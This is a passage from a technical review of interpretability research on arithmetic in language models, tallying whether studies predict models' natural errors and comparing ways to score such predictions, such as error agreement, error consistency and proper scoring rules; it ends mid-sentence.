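Some accounts do not cover natural errors because the network hardly makes any. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers, *a* and *b*, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113. The network turns each number into angles and adds the angles. It then scores every candidate answer *c* by summing terms of the form cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113) for a few whole numbers *k*. Every term is largest when *c* is the right answer. This algorithm is exact, so it implies no errors, and the trained network made almost none.

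Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks learn a different method for the same task, which they called the pizza algorithm. It multiplies each term by |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)|, where *p* is the number to divide by. With *p* = 59 and *k* = 1, the factor is 1 when the two numbers are equal but only about 0.03 when they differ by 29, so the right answer scores above the others by a much smaller margin. Networks compensate by using several values of *k*, because a pair with a small factor for one value usually has a larger factor for another.

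This account nearly predicts errors. It ranks all input pairs by the margin by which the network should get them right, but a fully trained network gets even the pairs with the smallest margins right. Researchers could stop training early and check whether the remaining errors fall on those pairs.

Pretrained models can also make too few errors on easy sums to study. Zhang and colleagues tested whether circuits reproduce a model's errors, but they left out addition because the models made only seven errors on the benchmark's public test questions.

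### Silent accounts that left the errors out

Researchers in other studies saw many errors but didn't analyse them. Stolfo and colleagues found that GPT-J answered fewer than 10% of three-number questions correctly. They turned to a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, and trained it further until it got about 40% right. After this training, a group of late MLP blocks that mattered for two-number questions began to matter for three-number ones too. This change may help explain why the model failed before the extra training, but they didn't use it to explain any wrong answers.

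Many researchers discard errors at the start because they want to study the computation when it works. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, kept only questions that their Llama 2 models answered correctly. They found that fewer than 5% of attention heads matter much for arithmetic, and that disabling the key heads and MLP blocks cut accuracy by around 70%.

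Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, gave Llama 3.2 3B expressions with three numbers and two operators, such as 2 + 3 × 3. The model got 4,401 of 8,547 right, and they analysed only those. They found that the model's activations at each operator show whether that operator should be applied first or second. Swapping some of these activation values between the plus and the times sign changed the model's top answer in several examples.

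The discarded answers could have provided a good test. If the model sometimes loses track of which operator comes first, it should sometimes answer 2 + 3 × 3 with 15, the result of working from left to right, instead of 11. Counting how many of the 4,146 wrong answers match the left-to-right result would have taken a few lines of code.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, also implies a particular wrong answer. It traces how the model adds 36 + 59. One pathway estimates the size of the sum, while another computes its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Combining the two gives 95. If the estimate were too low by more than 5, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, so this mechanism should produce errors of exactly 10. The paper doesn't report whether Haiku makes such errors. *Modular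 Arithmetic*, which found separate groups of neurons for different digits, doesn't report on natural errors either.

### Errors caused by an intervention

Several of the silent accounts do describe wrong answers, sometimes very precisely, but only induced ones. They form a group of their own.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied a version of GPT-2 XL that they had trained to add. They describe its activations as a mixture of waves, or Fourier components, that repeat as numbers get larger. In Bolton and colleagues' summary, the MLP blocks use slow waves to approximate the size of the answer, and attention uses fast waves for modular arithmetic, such as finding the last digit.

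When Zhou and colleagues removed the slow waves from the MLP blocks, the model gave answers that were wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right units digit. Removing the fast waves from attention caused errors smaller than 6. Both results fit the account well. But the intact model got nearly every sum right, so there were few natural errors for the account to explain.

*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports a similar experiment on modular addition and subtraction. Keeping only five Fourier components preserved the network's accuracy, and removing those five lowered it by about 99 percentage points. The experiment shows which components the network needs, but almost any set of wrong answers would be consistent with such a large drop.

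*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) gives the most exact description of induced errors. Kruthoff trained two-layer networks to add three-digit numbers, and all six runs reached perfect accuracy. He then disabled the final MLP block. In sums where only the tens column produces a carry, the networks got the hundreds digit right 14% of the time, and in the other 86% the digit was exactly 1 too low. For example, they would answer 315 instead of 415 for 252 + 163.

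Disabling one attention head in the second layer had the opposite effect. The networks still added every needed carry, but they also added false ones. In sums with no carries, the tens digit was 1 too high 69% of the time. Kruthoff concluded that the head helps decide where a carry belongs and that the MLP block adds it. He based this conclusion on the induced errors, so they can't also count as errors it predicted.

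Wang and colleagues ran a comparable test on pretrained models that do make natural errors. For each length of carry chain, they disabled the two attention heads with the largest effect on that length. When a single column produced the carry, Gemma-7B's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 1.5%, and it gave the digit without the carry. Disabling random heads in the same layer lowered accuracy only to 96.8%.

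On sums with chains of ten carries, disabling the most important heads lowered Gemma's accuracy from 25.2% to 20.6% and Mistral-7B's from 17.9% to 17.1%. The intervention therefore had its largest effect on sums the models usually get right and almost none on sums they usually get wrong. Explaining natural errors, rather than induced ones, also requires showing when a component will fail without interference, and none of these interventions shows that.

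### Two more explanations after the fact

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, studied a different kind of natural error, in which a model fails to detect a wrong sum in a worked solution. In four small language models, they found attention heads that check whether the numbers in a solution match each other. These heads are in the middle layers, but the models compute the sum mostly in later layers, so the check happens before the model has the right answer to compare with.

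This account gives a plausible reason for failures that were already well known, so it counts as an explanation after the fact. It also implies that an error should be hardest to catch when the final answer repeats it. If a solution states 5 + 8 = 14 and then gives 13 as its final answer, the heads can detect the mismatch, but if the final answer is also 14, there is no mismatch to detect.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examines why transformers fail to learn multi-digit multiplication by ordinary training. It analyzes a network that succeeded with a different training method and finds that the network had learned to connect digits that are far apart. The paper concludes that ordinary training does not encourage a network to learn these connections. This may well explain why networks fail at the task, but it does not predict which products a given network will get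 wrong.

### The tally

In the table, "advance" means that a claim was derived and tested on inputs not yet run, and "known data" means that it was derived and tested on existing results. If a claim could reasonably be placed in a higher class, that class appears in brackets. A study counts as having scored a claim if it compared predicted and observed errors numerically. Interventions are listed only for studies that make no claim about natural errors.

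| Study | Model | Task or claim | Class | Basis | What it specified | Scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baeumel and colleagues | Mistral, Gemma | Five sets of three-digit sums | Advance | Internals | Inputs | No |
| Baeumel and colleagues | Llama-3 8B | Six-digit sums | Advance | Internals | Inputs | No |
| Baeumel and colleagues | Mistral, Gemma | Decline with more numbers | Known data | Internals | Rate | Yes |
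| Baeumel and colleagues | Mistral, Gemma | Particular wrong answers | Afterwards | Behaviour | Exact answer | No |
| Quirke and Barez | One-layer transformer | Five-digit addition | Afterwards (advance) | Internals | Inputs | No |
| Quirke and colleagues | Early small transformers | Addition | Afterwards | Internals | Inputs | No |
| *The Shape of Addition* | Qwen3-4B | Adding three numbers | Fitted | Both | Rate | Yes |
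| Bolton and colleagues | Qwen3.5-2B | Multiplication, noisy carry | Fitted | Behaviour | Rate | Yes |
| Bolton and colleagues | Qwen3.5-2B | Multiplication, odd or even digits | Afterwards | Behaviour | Kind of wrong digit | No |
| *A model of errors in transformers* | Frontier models | Addition, accuracy curve | Fitted | Behaviour | Rate | Yes |
| *A model of errors in transformers* | Gemini Pro | Addition with a new prompt | Fitted (advance) | Behaviour | Rate | Yes |
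| Bie and colleagues | Frontier models | Long addition, independent errors | Fitted | Behaviour | Rate | Yes |
| Bie and colleagues | GPT-5 and others | Long addition, period of three | Afterwards (known data) | Behaviour | Inputs | No |
| *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* | Language models | Three-digit addition | Fitted | Internals | Inputs, once run | Yes |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama-3 8B | Four operations | Afterwards | Internals | Nothing | No |
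| Naganna and colleagues | Three Llama models | Symbols, code and words | Afterwards | Internals | Nothing | No |
| Levy and Geva | Llama-3 8B | Adding several numbers | Afterwards | Internals | Size of error | No |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | Two-digit addition | Afterwards | Internals | Size of error | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral, Llama 2, Gemma | Long addition | Afterwards | Internals | Inputs | No |
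| *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* | Small transformer | Multiplication | Afterwards | Internals | Size of error | No |
| *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* | Language models | Subtraction | Afterwards | Internals | Missing minus sign | No |
| Bertolazzi and colleagues | Four small language models | Checking sums | Afterwards | Internals | Inputs | No |
| *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* | Transformers | Multiplication | Afterwards | Internals | Nothing | No |
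| Stolfo and colleagues | GPT-J and others | Four operations | Silent | Internals | – | – |
| Nanda and colleagues | One-layer transformer | Modular addition | Silent | Internals | – | – |
| Zhong and colleagues | Small transformers | Modular addition | Silent | Internals | – | – |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Two-digit addition | Silent | Internals | – | – |
| *Modular Arithmetic* | Language models | Addition | Silent | Internals | – | – |
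| Zhang, Wan and colleagues | Llama 2 | Four operations | Silent (induced only) | Internals | – | – |
| Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Two operators | Silent (induced only) | Internals | – | – |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | Addition | Silent (induced only) | Internals | Size of induced error | – |
| Kruthoff | Two-layer transformers | Three-digit addition | Silent (induced only) | Internals | Exact induced digit | – |
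| *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* | Network trained on synthetic languages | Modular addition and subtraction | Silent (induced only) | Internals | – | – |

Seventeen of the 27 studies address natural errors, and they make 23 separate claims about them. The totals include each study once, in its highest class.

| Class | Studies, strict | Studies, lenient | Claims, strict | Claims, lenient |
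|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Known data | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fitted | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Afterwards | 11 | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| Silent | 10 | 10 | – | – |
| Total | 27 | 27 | 23 | 23 |

The lenient and strict readings differ on three claims. The lenient reading accepts Quirke and Barez's claim that analysis predicted the failing case. It also credits *A model of errors in transformers* with guessing that a new prompt would make Gemini Pro follow the formula. Finally, it accepts that Bie and colleagues derived which models should show a period of three, although they already had the answers. If a reader doubts that the five sets of sums came after the rule, the strict total falls to one advance claim, the six-digit test, and the number of studies stays at one.

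All six fitted claims have a score, but neither of the strict advance predictions does. Baeumel and colleagues predicted which kinds of sum would be hard and reported the accuracy on each, but did not compare it with the 50% that their coin toss implies. Nobody predicted an exact wrong answer and then checked whether the model gave it, although Quirke and Barez's pseudocode would have made that possible.

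The division between internals and behaviour is less clear than the table suggests. The table lists the basis of *The Shape of Addition* as both because the paper uses probes but also infers the network's internal carry from the answer. If a digit is 1 too low, the paper assumes the network added the column itself correctly and treats the error as a lost carry.

### What biases the count

Quirke and Barez's claim is hard to classify because a paper's sections rarely follow the order in which the researchers did the work. The reordering can also hide predictions. A group that correctly predicted which sums would fail might present the whole result as an explanation because that reads better, and its paper would then fall into the "afterwards" class.

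Failed predictions are a bigger problem, since many of them are probably never published. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) blames authors' reluctance to report negative results and journals' preference for positive ones. Suppose ten groups use a mechanism to predict which inputs a model will get wrong, and two of them are right. If only those two publish, the tally would show two successes in two attempts instead of two in ten. Both of the strict advance predictions were at least roughly right, but if failures go unpublished, we would expect that result whether such predictions usually succeed or usually fail.

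Work on other networks suggests that failures could be common. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud set numerical thresholds before testing 15 hypotheses about small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Thirteen of the hypotheses failed. He then tested one claim blind on 300 new networks, and 97.8% of its positive predictions were correct. The 13-in-15 figure can't be applied directly to arithmetic, but readers of an ordinary paper would probably have seen only the hypotheses that passed.

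*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a claim that misses a threshold set before the analysis has failed in a specific way, so researchers can't quietly replace it with a weaker one. According to the paper, three of the project's most useful results came from such failures. None of the arithmetic studies seems to have set such a threshold for natural errors.

I also found no public, dated record of predictions for any of the 27 studies. The closest is the lookahead rule, which was already public when the researchers who proposed it reported results for larger models. A dated file in a public code repository would be enough to record predictions for a small network that nobody has trained yet, and it would take almost no effort.

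*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) suggests that preregistration could worsen publication bias by pushing researchers towards predictably positive results. In arithmetic, the safe choice would be to register the prediction that carry cascades are hard, which researchers can make without explaining how the network works.

Registered reports, described in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021), deal with part of this problem. Journals accept a study based on its question and methods and publish it whatever the result, so a failed prediction would still appear. Checking finished papers is less useful here. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes using a language model to check whether a written explanation contains the required kinds of evidence. This could reveal a missing test, but not whether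 a prediction was made before the result was known.

The search favoured papers that discuss errors because some of its keywords were about errors. A broader search would mostly add accounts that neither predicted nor explained errors, such as further work on modular addition, so their share is probably too low here. The number of advance predictions is less sensitive to this bias, but the strict count is only one study, so a single overlooked paper would double it.

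## Scoring predictions one input at a time

Neither of the strict advance predictions of arithmetic errors came with a score, so it is hard to say how accurate they were. The obvious score is the share of inputs on which an account gives the same answer as the network, but if the network is usually right, this share depends almost entirely on the inputs the network gets right.

### Why averages hide the errors

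Ranking accounts of a network by how often they agree with it can favor one that predicts none of its errors. Suppose a network gets 950 of 1,000 sums right. An account that predicts the right answer to every sum agrees with the network 95% of the time. A second account predicts 100 wrong answers, of which 40 exactly match the network's wrong answers and 60 are for sums the network gets right. This account agrees with the network on 890 successes and 40 errors, or 93% of the time.

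Average faithfulness, a common score for circuits, has the same weakness. Researchers often compute it from the margin by which the logit of the right answer exceeds that of the best wrong answer, averaged over many inputs. Suppose the network favours the right answer by 4 logits on the 950 sums it gets right, and a wrong answer by 1 logit on the other 50. Its average margin is 3.75. A circuit that favours the right answer by 3.75 logits on every sum has the same average, so it scores as perfectly faithful even though it reproduces none of the network's 50 errors.

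### Correct agreement and error agreement

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the network's successes and errors separately. Let *M*(*x*) be the network's answer to input *x*, *C*(*x*) the answer from the circuit or account, and *y*(*x*) the correct answer.

*Correct agreement* = *P*(*C*(*x*) = *M*(*x*) | *M*(*x*) = *y*(*x*))

*Error agreement* = *P*(*C*(*x*) = *M*(*x*) | *M*(*x*) ≠ *y*(*x*))

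Gap = correct agreement − error agreement

In the example, the first account has a correct agreement of 100% and an error agreement of 0%, while the second has 93.7% and 80%. If the network's error rate is ε, overall agreement equals (1 − ε) times correct agreement plus ε times error agreement. With an error rate of 5%, reproducing all of the errors instead of none would raise an account's overall agreement by only five percentage points.

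Error agreement is a strict standard because it requires the same wrong answer. For 246 + 155 = 401, the lookahead rule can produce 301, but Baeumel and colleagues reported that the network answered 391. In that case, the rule correctly predicts an error, but the prediction doesn't count towards error agreement. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting how often the circuit gives any wrong answer on the network's errors. Subtracting error agreement from this figure gives the share of errors on which the circuit gives a different wrong answer.

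A given error agreement is also more impressive when a task has more possible answers. Random guessing reproduces about half of the errors if there are two possible answers, but only about one in a hundred if there are a hundred. The score means little unless the circuit's size is known, because a circuit that contains the whole network reproduces every error without explaining any of them.

### Circuits that leave out the errors

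Zhang and colleagues applied these measures to eight combinations of model and task. They looked most closely at GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a name-completion task. In one prompt, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital and Courtney gives a bone to someone. The right continuation is Sara, and the only other answer they considered is Courtney. The model chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 test prompts.

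They tested a well-known circuit that other researchers had built by hand, along with circuits from three automated methods, ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. The automated methods search for circuits that match the full model's output, including on prompts the model gets wrong. In the table, an edge is a connection between two components, and a faithfulness of 1 means the circuit has the same average margin as the model. The last column gives scores for resample ablation, which replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a prompt containing three different names. The other scores are for mean ablation, which uses average activations instead.

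| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement | Error agreement, resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 17.6% |

Under mean ablation, all four circuits reproduce nearly all of the model's successes but fewer than half of its errors. The handmade circuit's faithfulness of 0.956 would normally count as excellent. Edge Pruning's score of 1.486 means its circuit favours the right name more strongly than GPT-2 does, perhaps because it leaves out the parts that push the model towards the wrong one. Error agreement was still low, from 8.1% to 44.0%, under a third kind of ablation, which replaces each missing component with a constant tuned to keep the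 output close to the model's.

A smaller gap isn't always an improvement. In a second task, a four-layer transformer completes the documentation of a Python function and gets about 35% of the prompts wrong. Switching from mean to resample ablation reduced the handmade circuit's gap from 41.3 points to 8.2, mainly because its agreement with the model on prompts the model got right fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. On the same task, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the successes, so circuits don't necessarily miss the errors.

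Automated methods can reproduce errors less well than successes even when they see many errors. When Gemma-2 2B answered hard multiple-choice science questions, 38.4% of the examples used to find the circuit were errors, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the successes and only 54.4% of the errors. In the name task, giving errors half of the total weight raised ACDC's average agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered its agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. Because GPT-2 gets fewer than 1% of these prompts wrong, this weighting would lower overall agreement from about 98% to 91%.

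### Adding the missing parts

Zhang and colleagues then searched for the parts of GPT-2 that the handmade circuit was missing. An automated search added attention heads at particular positions in the sentence, rewarding additions that reproduced more errors and penalising those that lost too many successes. The final circuit had 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors, error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, and correct agreement fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. The larger circuit matched 137 more errors but 106 fewer successes, so overall agreement rose by only about 0.1 percentage points.

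Adding the same number of heads at random, in a similar arrangement, gave an error agreement of 17% to 41%. The search also beat a much simpler fix, which adds a constant to the score of the repeated name (Courtney, in the example). With the constant set to give the same correct agreement, this fix reproduced only 20.4% of the errors.

The additions also helped explain the errors. Some heads in the original circuit make later heads less likely to copy the repeated name, and information about the object in the sentence can interfere with them. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the object information with that from a sentence about a snack, the larger circuit gave the right name on 107 of the 137 newly matched errors. This fits an earlier finding in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) that the individual prompts on which the handmade circuit differs most from GPT-2 mention romantic objects,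 such as a kiss or a necklace.

The larger circuit counts as fitted to observed errors under the scheme used for the arithmetic accounts, because the search used hundreds of known errors to choose the additions, and the new prompts were of the same kind. Even so, the experiment shows that the original circuit's low agreement on errors wasn't due to randomness in the errors.

### Small margins and simple biases

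A network usually makes errors when the margin between its top two answers is small, so even a slightly inaccurate circuit might flip those answers by accident. To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that had nearly the same margin. The handmade circuit's gap on the name task fell only slightly, from 84.3 points to 80.1, while EAP-IG's gap under resample ablation fell from 46.4 points to 21.6.

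On the science questions, small margins explain much more. A circuit with 2% of Llama-3.1 8B's edges reproduced 80.0% of all successes on the harder questions, but only 46.7% of the successes with margins as small as those of the errors. It reproduced 54.9% of the errors, so it did better on errors than on equally uncertain successes.

Simple biases can also account for many errors. On the same questions, adding a fixed preference for certain answer letters to a Qwen-2.5 circuit's output raised its error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% and its correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3%. An account of how a network does arithmetic should be compared with a similarly simple baseline. For example, if a network tends to answer 10 too low, subtracting 10 from the correct answer would predict those errors without any theory of how the network adds.

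### A mechanism that scored 0.71 on the errors

An account can score fairly high on inputs the model gets wrong without reproducing the errors. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) asked Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model, to say yes only if a given price was between two limits. They proposed that Alpaca checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one, and says yes if both are true.

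Researchers tested this account by copying part of Alpaca's activations from one question to another. For example, when the question is whether $3.50 falls between $1.30 and $8.55, the answer is yes. If they copy in the result of the upper-limit check from a question about $9.50, the answer should change to no. The account's score is the share of swaps after which Alpaca gives the answer the account implies.

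| Questions | Alpaca's accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85% | 0.86 |
| Only those Alpaca got right | 100% | 0.88 |
| 1,000 that Alpaca got wrong | 0% | 0.71 |

The test scored about 0.50 with randomly chosen directions in the activations, so 0.71 is well above chance. Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca probably uses the same mechanism on the questions it gets wrong and narrowly misses the right answer. That is plausible, but the two checks always lead to the right answer, so the account's error agreement is zero. The 0.71 score shows that the checks still influence the output when Alpaca fails, but not why it fails. Two rejected accounts scored about the same on all questions (0.70 and 0.72), although chance was higher for them, at about 0.60.

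Wu and colleagues acknowledge the limitation, noting that an account of an imperfect model could still score 100%, but only if it explained the model's errors. They had excluded price ranges narrower than $2.50 or wider than $7.50 because Alpaca made too many errors on them, which removed some of the most useful examples for building such an account.

### Subtraction, and how little 56 errors can settle

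Zhang and colleagues scored only one arithmetic task, subtraction in Llama-3.1 8B with answers from 0 to 99. The model got 56 of 1,000 test questions wrong. It made only seven errors in addition, too few to score. The researchers left out Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 because those models write numbers digit by digit, and the method needs single-token answers.

They plotted correct and error agreement for subtraction circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges up to the whole network, but didn't state the values. They reported that the circuits' faithfulness differed from the full model's by 0.0036 on average, the best result of the six settings they took from this benchmark. Circuits with at least a fifth of the edges account for 80% of the weight in that average, and the model answered 94% of the underlying questions correctly. The average is therefore compatible with almost any error agreement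 in the smaller circuits.

Even exact values for error agreement would be imprecise, because their precision depends on the number of errors, not the number of questions. The table gives exact 95% confidence intervals. All the results in it are hypothetical except the last, which is for the enlarged name circuit.

| Errors reproduced | Error agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 0% | 0–41% |
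| 3 of 7 | 43% | 10–82% |
| 7 of 7 | 100% | 59–100% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 27–73% |
| 28 of 56 | 50% | 36–64% |
| 169 of 225 | 75% | 69–81% |

If an account reproduces three of seven errors, the share it would reproduce of all the network's errors might be as low as a tenth or as high as four-fifths. With 56 errors, a researcher can tell a very good account from a very bad one, but not an account that reproduces 40% of errors from one that reproduces 60%. Controls reduce the number of usable errors further. Only 20 of the 56 subtraction errors could be paired with a correct answer of similar margin, presumably because the model was rarely so unsure when it was right.

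*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against confidence intervals based on the normal distribution when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. For seven errors out of seven, the simplest such interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

Estimating an error agreement near 50% to within five points takes about 385 errors. At Llama's error rate on subtraction, collecting these requires roughly 6,900 questions. Writing and checking that many science questions would take people a lot of work, but a short program can generate 6,900 subtractions almost instantly.

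### Scores that need less than the exact answer

Few accounts of arithmetic predict exact wrong answers, so most need a more lenient score. If an account only lists the inputs the network should get wrong, *recall* is the share of the network's errors that are on the list, and *precision* is the share of the list that the network gets wrong. The table uses the earlier example of a network with 50 errors in 1,000 sums.

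| Score | What the account must provide | Always right | Predicts 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | An answer to every input | 95% | 93% |
| Error agreement | An answer to every input | 0% | 80% |
| Recall | A list of failing inputs | 0% | 80% |
| Precision | A list of failing inputs | Undefined | 40% |
| Error consistency | A list of failing inputs | 0 | 0.50 |

*Error consistency* corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to compare how people and neural networks recognise images. It uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. If the two sides have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are unrelated, they should both be right or both be wrong on a share *c*exp of the inputs:

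*c*exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

κ = (*c*obs − *c*exp)/(1 − *c*exp)

Here *c*obs is the observed share. A κ of 0 means the errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they fall on exactly the same inputs. The correction matters most when accuracy is high. As *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of inputs.

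For the account that predicts 100 errors, *c*obs is 0.93 and *c*exp is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86, so κ is 0.07/0.14 = 0.5. For the account that is always right, *c*obs and *c*exp are both 0.95, so κ is 0. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that κ is always 0 when exactly one side is perfect. This is useful here because an account can't score well just by solving the task.

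Error consistency has drawbacks too. It can't be high if the two accuracies differ much. An account that predicts 100 errors for a network that makes 50 can't score above 0.64, even if it predicts all 50 correctly. Klein and colleagues also found that the confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. And the score doesn't depend on which wrong answers are given, so the lookahead rule would get full credit for predicting 301 when the model answered 391.

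More recent measures deal with this last problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* proposes a chance-corrected score that counts different wrong answers as a disagreement. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) leaves out inputs that both sides get right and measures how often they give the same wrong answer on the rest. In the example, the network or the second account is wrong on 110 sums, and they give the same wrong answer on 40 of them, or 36% before any correction for chance. Missed errors and false alarms both lower this figure.

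No score of this kind can show that an account has the right mechanism. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of the sorting methods quicksort and mergesort, which always produce the same output by different steps. They treat matching errors as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two systems use the same strategy.

### Scoring predictions that are probabilities

The lookahead rule gives 147 + 255 a 50% chance of failing, and listing the sum as a failure discards that probability. The usual solution is a *proper scoring rule*, which *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) defines as one under which forecasters never lose by reporting the probability they believe.

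*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) reviews the two best-known proper scoring rules, the Brier score (1950) and the logarithmic score (1952). If an account gives an input a probability *p* of failing, its Brier score is (1 − *p*)² if the input fails and *p*² if it doesn't. Its log score is −ln *p* if the input fails and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and researchers average them over all inputs.

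In Baeumel and colleagues' results, Mistral-7B got the hundreds digit wrong about 26% of the time when the tens digits added up to 9, averaged over sums with and without a carry from the units. It made no such errors on the other kinds of sum. About a tenth of random sums have tens digits that add up to 9, so Mistral should get the hundreds digit wrong on roughly 2.6% of all random sums.

| Prediction | Brier score | Log score |
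|---|---|---|
| No sum fails | 0.026 | Infinite |
| Every sum has a 2.6% chance of failing | 0.026 | 0.122 |
| Lookahead rule, with a 50% chance when the tens sum to 9 | 0.025 | 0.069 |
| Lookahead rule, with a 26% chance when the tens sum to 9 | 0.019 | 0.058 |

The original rule scores barely better than predicting no errors when measured by the Brier score. It identifies the right sums, but giving them a 50% chance of error overstates how often they fail, which cancels nearly all of the benefit. The version that uses 26% does much better, but it takes that figure from the errors it is meant to predict. The original rule's advantage is clearer under the log score, which gives more credit for correctly treating the other 90% of sums as safe.

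The log score is much harsher when a sum that should be safe goes wrong. It is infinite when an outcome occurs that the forecast gave zero probability, as *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) explains. Llama-3 70B got many digits wrong in six-digit sums without carries, which the rule predicts will be correct, so the rule's log score for that model is infinite. To use this score, a forecaster has to give every sum a small chance of failure, and should choose that chance before seeing the results.

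### The model's own confidence and trained probes

An account also needs to do better than methods that detect errors without explaining them. The method that takes the least compute uses the model's own confidence, such as the probability it gives to its chosen answer. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on the individual steps of Llama 3.1 8B's written-out arithmetic. It measured how often each method ranked a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 50%.

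| Method | Wrong step ranked as more suspicious |
|---|---|
| Probes on average activations | 54% |
| Probability of the chosen tokens | 62% |
| Energy, a measure based on all the logits | 76% |
| Classifier trained on a graph of the model's computation | 92% |

The graph traces which internal features influenced the output, and the classifier learned from summary statistics such as the number of active features. The classifier's score of 92% shows that the model's internals contain a good deal of information about errors that isn't reflected in its confidence. But to catch 95% of the wrong steps, the classifier would also flag 37% of the right ones. A classifier trained on these steps scored 57% on school word problems, below the 63% for energy.

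Zhao and colleagues also used the graph to explain one error. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), Llama correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7. One feature associated with multiplication was unusually active, and when they switched it off, the model added first and reached the right answer, 147. This is good causal evidence about a natural error, but it covers only one case, which was explained after the fact.

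Probes did far better in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* than in Zhao and colleagues' work. The best detectors were right 94.6% to 95.8% of the time on three-digit additions by Gemma 2 2B, depending on the prompt. They read the activations at the equals sign, just before the answer, which may explain the improvement, though the models and tasks also differed. Without further training, the detectors were about 85% accurate on equations within word problems, and a version trained on longer additions reached 72% on free-form reasoning.

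These accuracies come from test sets with about as many wrong answers as right ones, but Gemma got only 1.04% of the additions wrong. If a detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds of answer, then in 10,000 additions at that error rate it will catch about 99 of the 104 errors and raise about 495 false alarms. Its precision is therefore about 17%, and its overall accuracy of 95% is lower than the 99% achieved by assuming that Gemma is always right.

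Which baseline an account should beat depends on the information it uses. Confidence and probes both require the model to process the sum first, so an account that works from the sum alone can be valuable even if it is less accurate than they are. It mainly has to beat the task-only baseline. But Nikankin and colleagues' measure of how strongly neurons support the right answer needs the activations for each question, so it should at least beat the model's confidence.

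The Gemma results are also excellent for scoring accounts. They cover 319,972 additions, nearly all the possible ones with two three-digit numbers and a sum below 1,000. They include 3,329 errors, enough to measure error agreement to within two percentage points. Almost all the errors have a wrong hundreds digit, as the lookahead rule predicts. But 2,203 also have a wrong tens digit, which the rule predicts will be correct because the carry into it depends only on the next column. The rule's error agreement on this model therefore can't be higher than 34%, however well it identifies the sums the model gets wrong.

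## Scoring predicted error rates and distributions

Few accounts of arithmetic predict an answer for every sum, so researchers can't score most of them one input at a time. These accounts can still predict results for groups of sums, for example that a network will get half of all carry cascades wrong, or that its wrong answers will mostly be off by 10. The lookahead rule is a good test case for scoring such predictions, because Baeumel and colleagues published both a predicted accuracy and enough results to test it.

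### Where errors fall, how often, and which ones

Take a kind of sum *x* and a kind of wrong answer *k*. The share of all test questions on which a network gives that wrong answer to that kind of sum is

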